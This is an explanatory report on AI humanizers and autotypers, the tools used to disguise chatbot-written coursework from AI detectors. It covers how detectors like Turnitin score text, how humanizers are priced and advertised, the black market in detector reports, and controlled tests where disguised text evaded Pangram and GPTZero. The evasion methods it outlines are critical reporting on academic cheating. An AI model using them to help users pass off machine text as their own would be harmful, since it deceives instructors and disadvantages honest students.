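# AI Humanizers and Academic Integrity: How Tools That Disguise Machine-Written Text Affect Universities, and the Ethics of Selling Them

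## What AI humanizers are and why universities worry about them

An AI humanizer rewrites machine-written text so that it reads as human-written or scores as human-written on an AI detector. The text usually comes from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI detector is software that estimates the likelihood that such a model wrote a passage. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE* and found that the sellers market mainly to students, though some target marketers who want machine-written blog posts to get past search engines' filters. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, so they have a commercial stake in the subject.

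Universities worry about humanizers because a large part of many degrees depends on work that students do unsupervised. If a student can hand in a chatbot's essay undetected, the mark is a poor measure of what the student knows. Humanizers also attract honest students who fear that a detector will flag their own writing, as sometimes happens.

### One essay, from the chatbot to the instructor

A student with a 1,500-word history essay due in the morning might give the question to a chatbot, even though her course forbids AI. Chopra reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) that chatbots can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds.

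A humanizer takes machine-written text and returns roughly the same argument in different words. Masrour and colleagues found that some humanizers keep each sentence's structure and swap in synonyms, while others, often language models themselves, reword whole paragraphs and add or delete sentences. Paraphrasing software does something similar, and the line between the two is blurry. Marks writes in *How AI to human rewriter services are challenging academic integrity*, a post on a detector company's blog, that a paraphraser tends to preserve the structure of its source, while a humanizer need not. Purpose is probably a better test, because people reword text for many reasons, but a humanizer is meant to hide where the text came from.

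Her instructor asks for the essay as an online document because such files keep a version history, where an essay pasted in whole shows up as a single block. So the student uses an autotyper, a tool that enters finished text into a document slowly, with invented typos and revisions, to make the file's history resemble that of an essay typed by hand. Proctorio, which sells exam-monitoring software, explains that autotypers emerged partly because instructors had begun to check version histories. Some humanizer companies also sell autotypers. Undetectable AI, for example, lists a browser extension called *Human Auto Typer* for use with Google Docs.

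She then submits the essay. Many universities check essays with Turnitin, a company long known for its plagiarism checker. Turnitin's model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, based partly on the sentences around it, and labels the sentence as AI if the score exceeds a set threshold. The essay's overall score is the percentage of sentences labeled as AI. If 42 of 70 sentences exceed the threshold, the instructor sees 60%, with the suspect passages highlighted. If the humanizer works and only 10 exceed it, the overall score is 14%, but the instructor sees only an asterisk. Turnitin shows an asterisk in place of any score from 1 to 19% because it finds low scores less reliable.

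Even the instructor who sees a 60% score can do little with it alone. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells instructors not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* bars staff from making an allegation on a high score alone and requires them to look for other evidence, such as invented references, a sharp break from the student's earlier work, or an inability to produce drafts and notes. Drafts, notes, version history and oral explanations are known as process evidence, and the autotyper forges part of it. However, *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) says that many institutions treat the scores as evidence in misconduct cases, and that some set explicit thresholds above which disciplinary action may follow.

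### What a detector measures, and how it goes wrong

Detectors fall into two broad types. One measures how predictable the wording is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to be predictable to another language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing among at each step. If a model gives every word in a passage a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean. Detectors treat low perplexity as evidence of machine authorship. But people write predictable prose too, especially in disciplines with set phrases, and the University of Melbourne tells its staff to expect more false alarms where a task or a student's style is formulaic.

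The other family of detectors learns from examples. Developers collect many texts known to be written by humans and many known to be written by machines, then train a classifier, a program that sorts new texts by which group they more closely resemble. Turnitin's description of its own detector draws on both approaches. It explains the difference between human and machine prose in terms of word probabilities, but it also states that nobody programmed the model to compute perplexity and that the model found its own patterns in the training data. These statements are compatible, since a classifier can learn to use predictability without being told to. But Turnitin concedes that, as a result, it isn't always possible to explain why a particular passage scored high, which is awkward in a misconduct hearing.

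Detectors that rely on predictability also seem to be becoming less reliable. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had 2026 models rewrite passages of US government prose in a stereotypically machine-like style, then tested whether two such detectors could tell the rewrites from the originals. Given one of each, the detectors ranked the machine's version as the more machine-like less than 40% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. The test was harder than the task most instructors face, because the models rewrote human text instead of generating essays from scratch.

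A humanizer changes a text's wording to move it away from the patterns that detectors use to identify machine writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commercial humanizer made academic abstracts longer and their vocabulary plainer. The paper could not establish how the product does this, because its makers keep the method secret.

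A detector gives each text a score and flags those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags, and a miss is an AI-written text that it doesn't. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. With a higher threshold, a detector flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones. Turnitin aims to keep its false positives under 1% of documents and accepts that it will miss some AI-written text as a result. Where it reports that half of a document is AI-written, the true share could be as high as 65%.

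According to Turnitin's own 2023 test results, reported by the University of Melbourne, its detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human-written ones. If a faculty receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by chatbots, the detector would correctly flag about 84 and wrongly flag about 6, so about one in fifteen flagged students would be innocent. If all 100 students who cheated use a humanizer and the detector catches only 10 of them, the 6 false flags remain, and more than a third of the 16 flagged students are innocent. A humanizer therefore hides its user and also makes every remaining flag weaker evidence, which harms honest students.

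Even a low false-positive rate can also affect many essays. A teaching centre at Northern Illinois University assumes that each of the 2.235 million first-time students in the United States writes 10 essays a year, or more than 22 million in total. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detectors would wrongly flag over 220,000 essays from first-years alone.

### From essay mills to humanizers

Students were buying essays long before software could write them. In the nineteenth century, American fraternity houses kept files of old term papers for members to reuse, and by the 1950s ghostwriters were advertising on campuses. Businesses that sell made-to-order assignments to students are called essay mills. The broader term, contract cheating, dates from 2006, when the computer scientists Thomas Lancaster and Robert Clarke found students outsourcing their programming coursework on a website for freelance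 jobs. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, by Noëlle Gaumann and Michael Veale, defines contract cheating as submitting work for credit with non-permitted help from a third party, typically for payment. Several countries have outlawed essay mills, including England in 2022. Students who copied instead of buying could use paraphrasing software to reword a passage until a plagiarism checker no longer found a match.

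OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and according to Moorhouse and Jia, vendors of academic integrity software added AI detection within a few months. Turnitin launched its detector in early April 2023 and ran it on 38 million submissions in the first six weeks (THE Journal, *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*, 2023). By then the company was already making corrections. It doubled the minimum text length from 150 to 300 words and put an asterisk beside low scores, where false positives had proved more common. Wrongful accusations came just as quickly, and detectors were not the only source. Fortune (2023) described a Texas A&M professor who accused an entire class of using ChatGPT on their final assignments, though most of the students were later cleared.

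Humanizers followed within the year. Masrour and colleagues trace the boom to a 2023 Google Research study showing that a paraphrasing model could keep a text's meaning and still get past most detectors. Veale addressed the sellers, telling Times Higher Education in *Call to force AI firms to help universities catch essay cheats* that essay mills had moved from selling made-to-order essays to selling tools that disguise AI text.

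Turnitin responded to humanizers in August 2025 by announcing that its software could now detect text they had altered (Turnitin, 2025). The company won't disclose which humanizers the software recognises because it says a list would help students choose one that it doesn't. In June 2026, Constantin judged in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (2026) that humanizers and autotypers were beating the detectors.

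### Why an essay counted as proof

A contributor to Times Higher Education wrote that the purpose of an essay is to show that a student has done at least some reading, thinking and writing. Universities didn't watch students do this work, so they inferred it from the essay. That was reasonable because it was difficult to produce a decent essay without doing the work. A student could buy one, but that took time and money, and essay mills have been known to blackmail their customers. A student could also copy, but a plagiarism checker might find the source.

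Copying from a source left unusually good evidence. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that nobody could argue with a matched sentence and a publication date. A chatbot composes new text each time, so there is no source to match. Bought essays had already posed this problem on a smaller scale: Marks reports that 67% of instructors said they might not act on a suspicion of contract cheating for lack of evidence. Chatbots extended the problem to nearly every take-home assignment, at almost no cost to the student. Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, wrote that "most mental effort tied to writing is optional" now (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

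England's university regulator has come to a similar view of the assignments. Goldbach describes research that the regulator, the Office for Students, published with the charity Advance HE in November 2026. The researchers gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. They concluded that students do much of their assessed work unsupervised, and that many assessments "can be completed to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement from the student, sometimes in minutes.

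AI detectors were meant to restore some of the risk of being caught that plagiarism checkers had once created. Humanizers make detectors less reliable, and autotypers do the same to the next safeguard, the inspection of drafts. A university that can trust neither has to watch students work or question them about their essays. Disguise therefore does the most harm where a university has left its assignments unchanged and relied on detection to protect them. Constantin even argues that the tools aren't the real problem and that schools chose the wrong thing to measure. That is a fair long-term criticism, but in the meantime students who write their own essays are competing for marks with students who don't, and instructors can't help students whose failure to learn is hidden.

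### Three kinds of user

At least three kinds of student might paste an essay into the same humanizer, and they differ in what they have done and what they deserve. Public argument, however, tends to treat everyone who uses one as a cheat.

The student in the history course had a chatbot do her work even though she knew the rules forbade it. She uses the humanizer almost solely to hide this and avoid getting caught.

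Another student has worked out his own argument and used AI to polish the English, which his course allows. Karr and colleagues open with a similar contrast between an author who makes the claims and uses a model to refine the language and one who has the model produce everything. Detectors are poor at telling the two apart. In Karr and colleagues' experiment, two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that a model had only been asked to improve, although the instruction permitted heavier rewriting than a grammar check. Turnitin tells instructors that ordinary grammar corrections from a program like Grammarly mostly aren't flagged, but that the program's paraphrasing features probably will be. A student who can't tell which edits will be flagged, perhaps because English is his second or third language, has some reason to be nervous even if he has followed the rules.

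The last student used no AI and fears a false accusation. In an early test that Goldbach cites, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. HEPI, a British higher education think tank, raises this concern for international students in particular in *Catching the wrong students* (2026). Moorhouse and Jia describe businesses that profit from this anxiety by charging students to check their AI-likelihood scores before they submit. In *What "Humanize" Actually Means (and Why It Won't Help Your Writing)*, written for the detector company GPTZero, Barlow links the rising demand for humanizers to the fear of being flagged.

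Her position is the oddest of the three. She has broken no rule before she uses the humanizer, but once it has reworded her essay, she may be guilty of what she feared being accused of if her course bans AI. An instructor who looks only at the score cannot tell her apart from the student who wrote none of the essay.

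## How the tools are priced, advertised and sold

The companies that sell humanizers can't tell these students apart either, and they have little commercial reason to try. A subscription costs the same whether the buyer is hiding a chatbot's essay or protecting one she wrote herself. But companies do choose whom to advertise to, how openly to mention detectors, and what to warn customers about. Those choices have changed considerably since 2023.

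### The advertising archives in 2023

*AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, by Noëlle Gaumann and Michael Veale, examines whether laws against essay mills might also apply to AI companies. To find out who was selling what, Gaumann and Veale searched ordinary search engines and the public advert archives that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep. They ran the searches in the autumn of 2023, using words such as "essay", "coursework" and "dissertation", and grouped the companies by what they offered.

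Some companies sold complete essays, like essay mills, and used AI to compete on speed and price. Others specialised in genuine references, because instructors often believed they could recognise a chatbot's essay by its fake ones. The companies closest to today's humanizers sold what Gaumann and Veale called "plagiarism camouflage", which meant rewording a text so that Turnitin and similar checkers wouldn't catch it.

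Phrasly was the most open about helping users evade detection. It published a blog post called "How to Bypass Turnitin", ran Google adverts in the United Kingdom with the words "Bypass AI Detectors", and offered a refund if a detector caught its text. Its menu of writing styles included "Doctorate". QuillBot, a much larger paraphrasing service owned by the study-help company Course Hero, advertised itself as an article rewriter and avoided saying what students might use it to rewrite, but Gaumann and Veale thought it was selling the same service as Phrasly.

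A Swiss company was already using the fear of getting caught to sell its essay-writing app. It advertised heavily on TikTok with pictures of classrooms and of teachers spotting ChatGPT's work, and told viewers that the app's own texts would pass.

The study describes the market through examples and does not count companies, adverts or viewers. An archive search also misses sellers that find their customers in other ways. Gaumann and Veale found no adverts for EasyEssay.ai, although it offered much the same service as Phrasly.

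In 2023, AITaskWizard, an essay generator aimed at British school pupils, listed an "inbuild humanizer" among its features. Humanizers are now products in their own right, and Annie Chechitelli, the chief product officer at Turnitin, describes the companies behind them as a new category of "cheating providers". The big writing-software brands have begun to offer humanizers too, but advertise them in much more careful language than Phrasly does.

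### Prices

Some humanizers are free, including Grammarly's *Humanize AI* and the one that Originality.ai, a detector company, offers on its website. QuillBot's is free up to a limit, which Scribbr's *Best AI Humanizer Tools Compared* gives as 125 words at a time, six times a day, for a total of 750 words. The student from the history course, with 1,500 words due in the morning, would need two days' allowance. The limit is presumably meant to show her that the product works without letting her finish the assignment for free.

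Subscriptions to these tools are inexpensive. Scribbr lists QuillBot's premium plan at $8.33 a month with annual payment, or about $100 a year, the same price Gaumann and Veale recorded in 2023. AITaskWizard charged $3.99 a month at that time. HumanizeKit, a newer seller, charges $4.99 for its starter plan and compares itself with QuillBot, whose price it lists as $9.95. An essay mill charges for each essay, whereas a subscriber can put a whole year's coursework through one of these tools without paying extra.

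Prices are probably low because these businesses take little to set up. Gaumann and Veale found that most of the services they examined were wrappers, which add some instructions to the customer's text and pass it to a language model built by another company. They suspected that one person ran AITaskWizard. Its website had no terms and conditions and gave no location, and its domain registration was hidden. A business like that can appear in a week and disappear as fast, which makes it hard to count and harder to police. It also can't charge very much, because its customers could ask a general-purpose chatbot to reword their text instead, and they pay extra only for convenience and a promise that the text will get past detectors.

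### Promises and small print

Sellers differ most in how they word the promise to evade AI detectors. HumanizeKit tells readers that they are on its page because they need "AI detection bypass". Originality.ai is nearly as frank, saying that its *Free AI Humanizer*, which it also calls an "AI Bypasser", can help a user "draft undetectable AI text". On the tool's page, the company claims that the tool gets past "some" detectors in the headline, "many" further down, and then "most", with an asterisk.

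Grammarly describes nearly the same operation without promising to evade detectors. Its humanizer returns a text that "reads as if a human wrote it". The company says that the tool "does not aim to bypass detection" but concedes that the rewriting may remove features that detectors commonly flag. Both statements can be true, but a student who wants a lower detection score gets the same thing from the tool either way. The careful wording mostly affects what Grammarly can be blamed for.

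Warnings have also become more common. Essay mills have long told customers in their terms and conditions to use the essays only for reference. Gaumann and Veale found that the AI essay writers and camouflage services of 2023 had generic terms, none of which disclaimed the use of their output in assessed work. In 2026, Grammarly tells students to cite their use of AI and follow their school's policies, and says that disguising AI use where it is restricted "could constitute cheating or plagiarism". Originality.ai asks users to check the guidelines for their assignment first. Quetext's *Can an AI humanizer bypass AI detectors?* warns that using a humanizer to avoid detection may break academic rules even when it works.

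These warnings are accurate, and a student who reads them can't claim ignorance, but they could be better placed. Grammarly puts its plainest statement about cheating in an FAQ near the bottom of the page, well below the box where students paste their text. Originality.ai offers "academic" as one of four tones on the same page where it tells students to check whether AI is allowed.

Quetext also says that humanizers don't guarantee a pass on every detector, because detectors keep changing. Phrasly's refund offer seems much bolder, since the company loses money whenever a detector catches up with it, but the company risks only the price of a subscription, which is far less serious than the misconduct hearing a student risks. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether humanizers do what their sellers promise.

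### Social media, app stores and fake comparisons

By September 2024, Veale was warning in Times Higher Education of an explosion of companies selling cheap ways around cheating checks, many of them marketing aggressively to "anxious students" on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Nearly two years later, the New York Times reported that companies large and small were promoting such tools and causing serious trouble in schools, according to a short summary in Tech Brew's *The AI writing loop is eating itself*. Tech Brew's *typo your way out of trouble* lists autotypers among the methods now on offer.

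The summary singles out Grammarly, which tells students to use AI responsibly while running TikTok adverts that urge them to "choose edits that feel true to you". This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the slogan doesn't mention detectors and would suit an ordinary grammar checker. It does show that the language has moved far from "Bypass AI Detectors", and that an advert no longer has to name the problem for a worried student to recognise it.

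Some of the promotion has come through channels that look neutral. Soon after OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, The Cheat Sheet's *OpenAI/ChatGPT is Selling Tools to Sidestep AI Detection* reported that the top tool in the store's writing category was a humanizer. Another featured tool was advertised as writing like a human and "avoiding AI detection". The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating that is openly hostile to OpenAI, took this from a LinkedIn post, and the newsletter's writer admitted that he hadn't looked at the store himself. The same issue reported that a company selling a bypass tool had put out a press release calling its launch a monumental day for AI. Joseph Thibault, founder of the academic integrity company Cursive Technology, ran the press release through a detector, which scored it as 100% likely to be AI-generated.

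Humanizers are also advertised through comparison articles. *Which AI Humanization Tools Perform Best in 2026?* appears on CUNY Pressbooks, the City University of New York's publishing platform, in what purports to be a book on e-learning. It presents itself as an independent test of six humanizers on three texts, but it recommends Smodin to students submitting AI-assisted coursework and links to no other product. Its opening says that Smodin and one other tool lead on privacy and on evading detectors. Yet its own figures give Smodin an average cut in detector scores of 65 to 70%, against 85% for Undetectable AI, 78% for QuillBot and 74% for StealthGPT, and it later puts Smodin in the middle on privacy. None of these figures should be treated as measurements. The article is an example of marketing hosted at a university's web address, and a student who finds it through a search engine could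 easily mistake it for a university's advice.

### What YouTube tells students

The most careful study of promotion is *What Does YouTube Advise Students About Bypassing AI-Text Detection Tools?* Foltýnek and Newton (2025) tried to see what a student looking for help would find. On 10 July 2024 they searched YouTube for advice on getting past AI detectors, and separately for advice on studying with ChatGPT. They were logged out and had cleared their search history so that YouTube wouldn't tailor the results. They sorted by number of views and took the first 100 relevant videos of each kind. After excluding videos for which they couldn't get an English transcript, they had 82 on getting past detectors and 91 on studying.

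Foltýnek and Newton gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to pick out the main themes. Language models tend to give too much weight to whatever comes first in a long document, so the researchers ran the analysis three times with the videos in different orders. The order did affect the results. In one run the model emphasized a product called HIX Bypass, and in another it left the product out. The researchers had each watched ten of the most popular videos, and they compared the model's output with their own notes before agreeing on a final list.

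The 82 videos on getting past detectors together had about 6.4 million views. One six-minute video had almost 780,000, about an eighth of the total, while the median was 17,527. Several of the most popular came from channels with no particular connection to student life. The top one was about everyday uses of AI. The second, aimed at researchers, came from a channel that advises on publishing quickly and removing plagiarism, and the third came from a digital marketing channel.

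Foltýnek and Newton found nine themes in the videos, seven of which together form a step-by-step routine for disguising an essay. One step is to use a commercial humanizer, several of which are named in the videos. The other two themes were disclaimers and requests for comments and likes. One presenter conceded that "this may not be the most ethical way to complete your schoolwork" but promised that it was the most efficient.

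It is hard to say how much of this is paid advertising. The researchers excluded sponsored videos, but they judged most videos by title, so they may have missed promotions that the titles didn't reveal. HIX Bypass was mentioned 51 times in six transcripts, an average of more than eight per video. That is a lot for unpaid videos, and either enthusiasm or sales commissions could explain it.

Foltýnek and Newton were reassured that the study videos, meant to be the legitimate half of their sample, had a far larger audience than the other half. That comparison is less reliable than it seems. They give the study videos' total views as 51.6 million in one place and 61.6 million in another. The three most-watched study videos, one of which has 13 million views, give general advice on learning and time management and contain nothing about ChatGPT. Of the 91 study videos, 53% also suggested using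 ChatGPT to complete assignments, so a student looking for legitimate study tips was quite likely to come across that advice too. The researchers had the model check each transcript for these themes, and added metallurgy and astrophysics to test whether it would report themes that weren't there. It found neither in any transcript, which gives some confidence in the 53%.

The searches are now more than two years old, and a view doesn't show that anybody followed the advice. The study does show that the advice was free, popular and easy to find, so a student could learn that humanizers existed without seeing an advert.

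### Selling the detector and the disguise

Many of the companies that sell humanizers also sell the AI detectors that humanizers are supposed to defeat. In 2023, QuillBot's premium plan already included checks from Copyleaks, a plagiarism-detection company, so a student could reword a passage and see on the same site whether it would be flagged. QuillBot now has its own detector, which it promotes as more powerful and refined than others. Scribbr describes having the detector and the humanizer in one tool as a "unique advantage". The University of Hyderabad's library hosts a QuillBot manual that lists and links to QuillBot's detector and humanizer.

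Grammarly and Originality.ai also have the advantage of offering both a humanizer and a detector. Originality.ai uses its humanizer to advertise its detector, which it says is the only one the rewritten text can't fool. In 2024, Veale complained that some "institutional plagiarism checkers seem to be playing both sides of the market".

In the largest deal of this kind, Superhuman, the company formerly called Grammarly, announced on 23 June 2026 that it had agreed to buy GPTZero, one of the best-known detectors. GPTZero had 19 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, according to The Next Web's *A Princeton grad's $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman*. Education brings in about a third of Grammarly's annual revenue of more than $700 million, so schools and students would be a large market for the combined company, whether they buy the writing assistant or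 the detector.

Superhuman justifies the purchase by arguing that people increasingly want to know where a text came from, and that judging the finished text answers only part of that question. Grammarly's Authorship feature sorts text by whether the writer typed it, pasted it or generated it with AI. GPTZero's Replay records the writing keystroke by keystroke. For an honest student who fears an accusation, a record like this is far more useful than a humanizer, because she can show it to her instructor. *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GPTZero's founders, Edward Tian and Alex Cui, aren't really against using AI to write. On this view, a company can help people write with AI and also help readers see when they have.

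A humanizer doesn't fit this account very well, because Authorship is meant to show how a text was written and a humanizer makes that harder to see. The Next Web describes the combination as selling "the poison and the antidote in one suite". Grammarly recommends using the two together, so that the student rewrites the text and also discloses that she did. Some students will do so, but a student who wants to hide her use of AI will use only the humanizer, and Grammarly's description of the product mentions nothing that would stop her.

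Fear of detectors drives people to humanizers, and humanizers give universities a reason to pay for better detectors, so a company that owns both can profit from each round of the contest. It could even build a detector that catches its competitors' humanizers but is less likely to flag text from its own. No one has shown that any company does this. Originality.ai advertises the opposite, a humanizer that gets past other companies' detectors but is caught by its own, which is the safer of the two arrangements for a university. Grammarly's head of education has called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end", according to Tech Brew, which reported the remark alongside the purchase of GPTZero.

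### The trade in detector scores

Students cannot easily find out their detection score before they submit, because the Turnitin account belongs to the university and a free detector may give a different score from the one their instructor will see. A black market now sells them reports. Moorhouse and Jia, who teach English at the City University of Hong Kong, found numerous sellers on popular e-commerce sites offering reports from the same proprietary software that universities use. A report costs a few dollars. Students can buy one at a time, in bulk or by monthly subscription, and many sellers raise their prices when final essays are due. It is unclear how the sellers got access to software licensed only to institutions.

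Some buyers submit the same essay repeatedly, editing it until the score looks safe. The service complements a humanizer by letting students check whether the rewriting worked. It also appeals to students who have never used a humanizer and just want reassurance.

Students who pay a seller to check their drafts may end up falsely accused of plagiarism. Integrity software can store the texts it checks and compare later submissions with them. If a seller's account stores the draft, the student's real submission will match it and look plagiarised to the university. Sellers often promise that this won't happen, but Moorhouse and Jia found complaints from customers who said that it had happened to them and that accusations of plagiarism followed. A student who wrote every word of her essay could thus pay a few dollars to protect herself from one false accusation and face another, with far more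 convincing evidence against her. She would have nowhere to complain except the comments under the advert.

Moorhouse and Jia base this on what they saw on the sites and on conversations with students and colleagues. They think the practice is becoming common but say the size of the market is hard to know. Their observations come from Hong Kong, where many students write in a second language and have particular reason to worry about false positives, so the trade may be smaller elsewhere.

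### What a visit counts

Most sellers publish no customer numbers, so estimates of the humanizer market tend to rest on web traffic. An online directory of AI tools ranks *Humanize Ai* first among humanizers, with an estimated 9.8 million visits in December 2025, down from 10.6 million the month before. It ranks *WriteHuman* eighth, with about 600,000 visits. If these estimates are close to right, traffic is heavily concentrated, with the first site getting about sixteen times as many visits as the eighth. But the estimates are rough, and the directory isn't careful. It describes Humanize Ai, a tool used to reword essays, as a product that makes AI "relatable, empathetic, and socially aware".

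Even an exact count of visits would not show how many students use these tools. The directory lists only 4.8 million unique visits to Humanize Ai for the same month, so the average visitor came about twice. Adding up visits to several sites can also count the same student more than once, since a student who runs out of free words on one has reason to open another. The directory's entry for *Text-Humanizer* includes a warning that the combined total across tools doesn't represent distinct people. Some visits are also too short for much use. Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates website traffic, put the average visit to one small humanizer site that April at three seconds, which is barely enough time to paste a paragraph.

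Not all visitors to humanizer sites are students. Some sellers also target marketers, and Giray (2026) writes in *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity* that researchers use humanizers because they are under pressure to publish and fear being flagged. The students range from those hiding a chatbot's essay to those afraid of a false accusation, and visit totals count them all equally.

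Visit counts can also understate how many people use humanizers. If someone humanizes an essay inside Grammarly or QuillBot, traffic figures don't distinguish her from the millions who use those sites for grammar and paraphrasing. Both sites are part of the humanizer market, and in February 2026 Similarweb listed them first among the competitors of humanizeai.pro, a dedicated humanizer site. Humanizer visit counts also leave out students who ask an ordinary chatbot to reword their essays.

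Changes over time are also hard to interpret. WriteHuman lost 28% of its visits in December 2025, while Humanize Ai lost less than 8%. Students might have gone home for the holidays, a detector might have got better at catching WriteHuman's output, or a rival might have bought more adverts.

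## Controlled tests of detectors on disguised text

Controlled tests can show whether a humanizer works, unlike refund offers and visitor numbers, because the researchers produce the machine-written texts themselves and know which ones a detector should flag. But the results vary enormously. Pangram Labs' detector missed almost every disguised text in one careful test and almost none in another. Both tests also included a rival detector, GPTZero.

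### Academic abstracts before and after

Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame collected 642 abstracts of academic papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and 336 from 2023 to 2025, when an author might have used one. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite every abstract in three ways. For the lightest rewrite, the model saw only the abstract and improved its prose. For a heavier one, it could also consult the full paper. For the heaviest, it wrote a new abstract from the paper without seeing the original.

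Including the originals, this made 2,568 texts. The researchers ran all of them through one commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI, on a single setting. Pangram and GPTZero scored each text from 0 to 1 before and after humanizing, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag.

Before the abstracts were humanized, both detectors did best on those the model had written from scratch. For the recent papers, Pangram missed 2.7% of the from-scratch abstracts and GPTZero missed 14.9%. On the lightest rewrites, Pangram missed 19.9% and GPTZero 51.5%. Across all three kinds of abstract, Pangram missed 13.5% and GPTZero 38.4%.

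Pangram missed 96.6% of the humanized texts and GPTZero missed 96.1%. For the older papers, the figures were 98.5% and 96.0%. Pangram's average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, far below any threshold a university is likely to set. Running both detectors wouldn't have helped much either, because their scores agreed much less than before. The correlation between them fell from 0.74 to 0.19, where 1 means the detectors rank the texts in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

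Karr and colleagues also tried GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as a detector. It caught 80% of the humanized rewrites of recent papers, far more than the commercial products did. But it also flagged as AI-written 71% of the recent originals and 47% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which no chatbot could have written. An instructor who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it may well get a similarly unreliable answer.

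A flag on an abstract lightly polished with AI is a correct detection if the course bans AI, but a false alarm if the course allows students to polish their English with it. Pangram flagged 64% of the older polished abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* therefore concludes that honest editing is more likely to be punished than cheating with a humanizer.

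That conclusion needs some care, because it compares polished abstracts that never went through the humanizer with AI rewrites that did. When the recent polished abstracts were also humanized, the share Pangram flagged fell from 80% to under 4%. So the humanizer lowers the risk of being flagged for anyone who uses it, whether or not they cheated. This is arguably worse for universities, because a student who polishes her work with permission has as much reason to buy a humanizer as a student who had a chatbot write the whole essay.

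*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) also found that detectors react to light editing. When Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, made extremely minor edits to human-written texts, Pangram flagged 43% of them and GPTZero flagged 65%. GPTZero was stricter than Pangram here but more lenient in the Notre Dame test, so a university can't assume that one product will always be more lenient toward students who polish their writing with AI.

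The humanizer did not help writers who had certainly used no AI. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in their original form. After humanizing, GPTZero flagged four of them (1.3%) and Pangram flagged one (0.3%). These numbers are too small to show that humanizing an honest text is dangerous, but they do not support the idea that it protects the writer.

The originals from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%. The rates varied greatly by field, with Pangram flagging 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. But neither detector flagged any theology or political science abstracts from the earlier period, so a consistent bias against those fields' prose seems unlikely. Either some of the recent authors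 used AI, or academic prose has become more like chatbot writing. The researchers can't tell which, and they rightly avoid calling these flags false positives.

The test's main limits concern how far its results apply to coursework. It used published abstracts, which are compact, formulaic and written by professionals. They averaged 180 words before humanizing, and Turnitin won't score a text shorter than 300. The researchers also assumed that every model rewrite counted as AI-written, however light the edit. They used one model to write, one humanizer on one setting, and only English text. Pangram gave them access to its software, but such a bad result for Pangram doesn't suggest favouritism.

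### Why another test found the opposite

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a larger test and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Pangram. The researchers, at the University of Chicago's business school, gathered 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. For each passage, four language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a matching one of about the same length. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free open-source detector. They then ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, another commercial humanizer, and scored them again with the detectors.

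The three commercial detectors performed similarly on undisguised passages. Across the models and kinds of writing tested, Pangram missed at most 2%, Originality.ai at most about 4% and GPTZero at most 7%. The test favored the detectors, because the researchers had set each one's threshold to suit the passages it was scoring. The differences were much larger on passages disguised with StealthGPT. Pangram missed between 0 and 5%, Originality.ai between 2 and 21%, and GPTZero between 26 and 77%. Pangram caught every humanized novel excerpt and résumé.

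Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized passages in the Chicago test and more than 95% in the Notre Dame test. Text length can't explain the gap, because Pangram caught at least 95% of the product reviews in the Chicago test even though they averaged about 80 words, less than half the length of the abstracts.

The choice of humanizer is a more likely explanation. A detector can learn to recognise a humanizer's output if it is trained on enough of it, which is how Masrour and colleagues trained a classifier for Pangram. It may do much worse on a humanizer it hasn't seen, or on a new version of one it has. Pangram reported in 2025 that its detector caught 95.6% of text from StealthGPT, in line with the Chicago result, and 90.3% of text from Undetectable AI. Karr and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram on text from version 11 of Undetectable AI and found that it caught about 3%. If both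 figures are roughly right, Undetectable AI probably changed in between, and Pangram hadn't yet adapted. Genre may also have contributed, since abstracts are an unusual kind of prose. Settling the question would require running the same version of each humanizer on both sets of texts.

Jabarian and Imas expected something like this. They describe detection as an arms race and recommend regular public audits, which they compare to regulators' stress tests of banks. A university that bought a detector because of their 2025 results would have had no warning of what Karr and colleagues found a year later.

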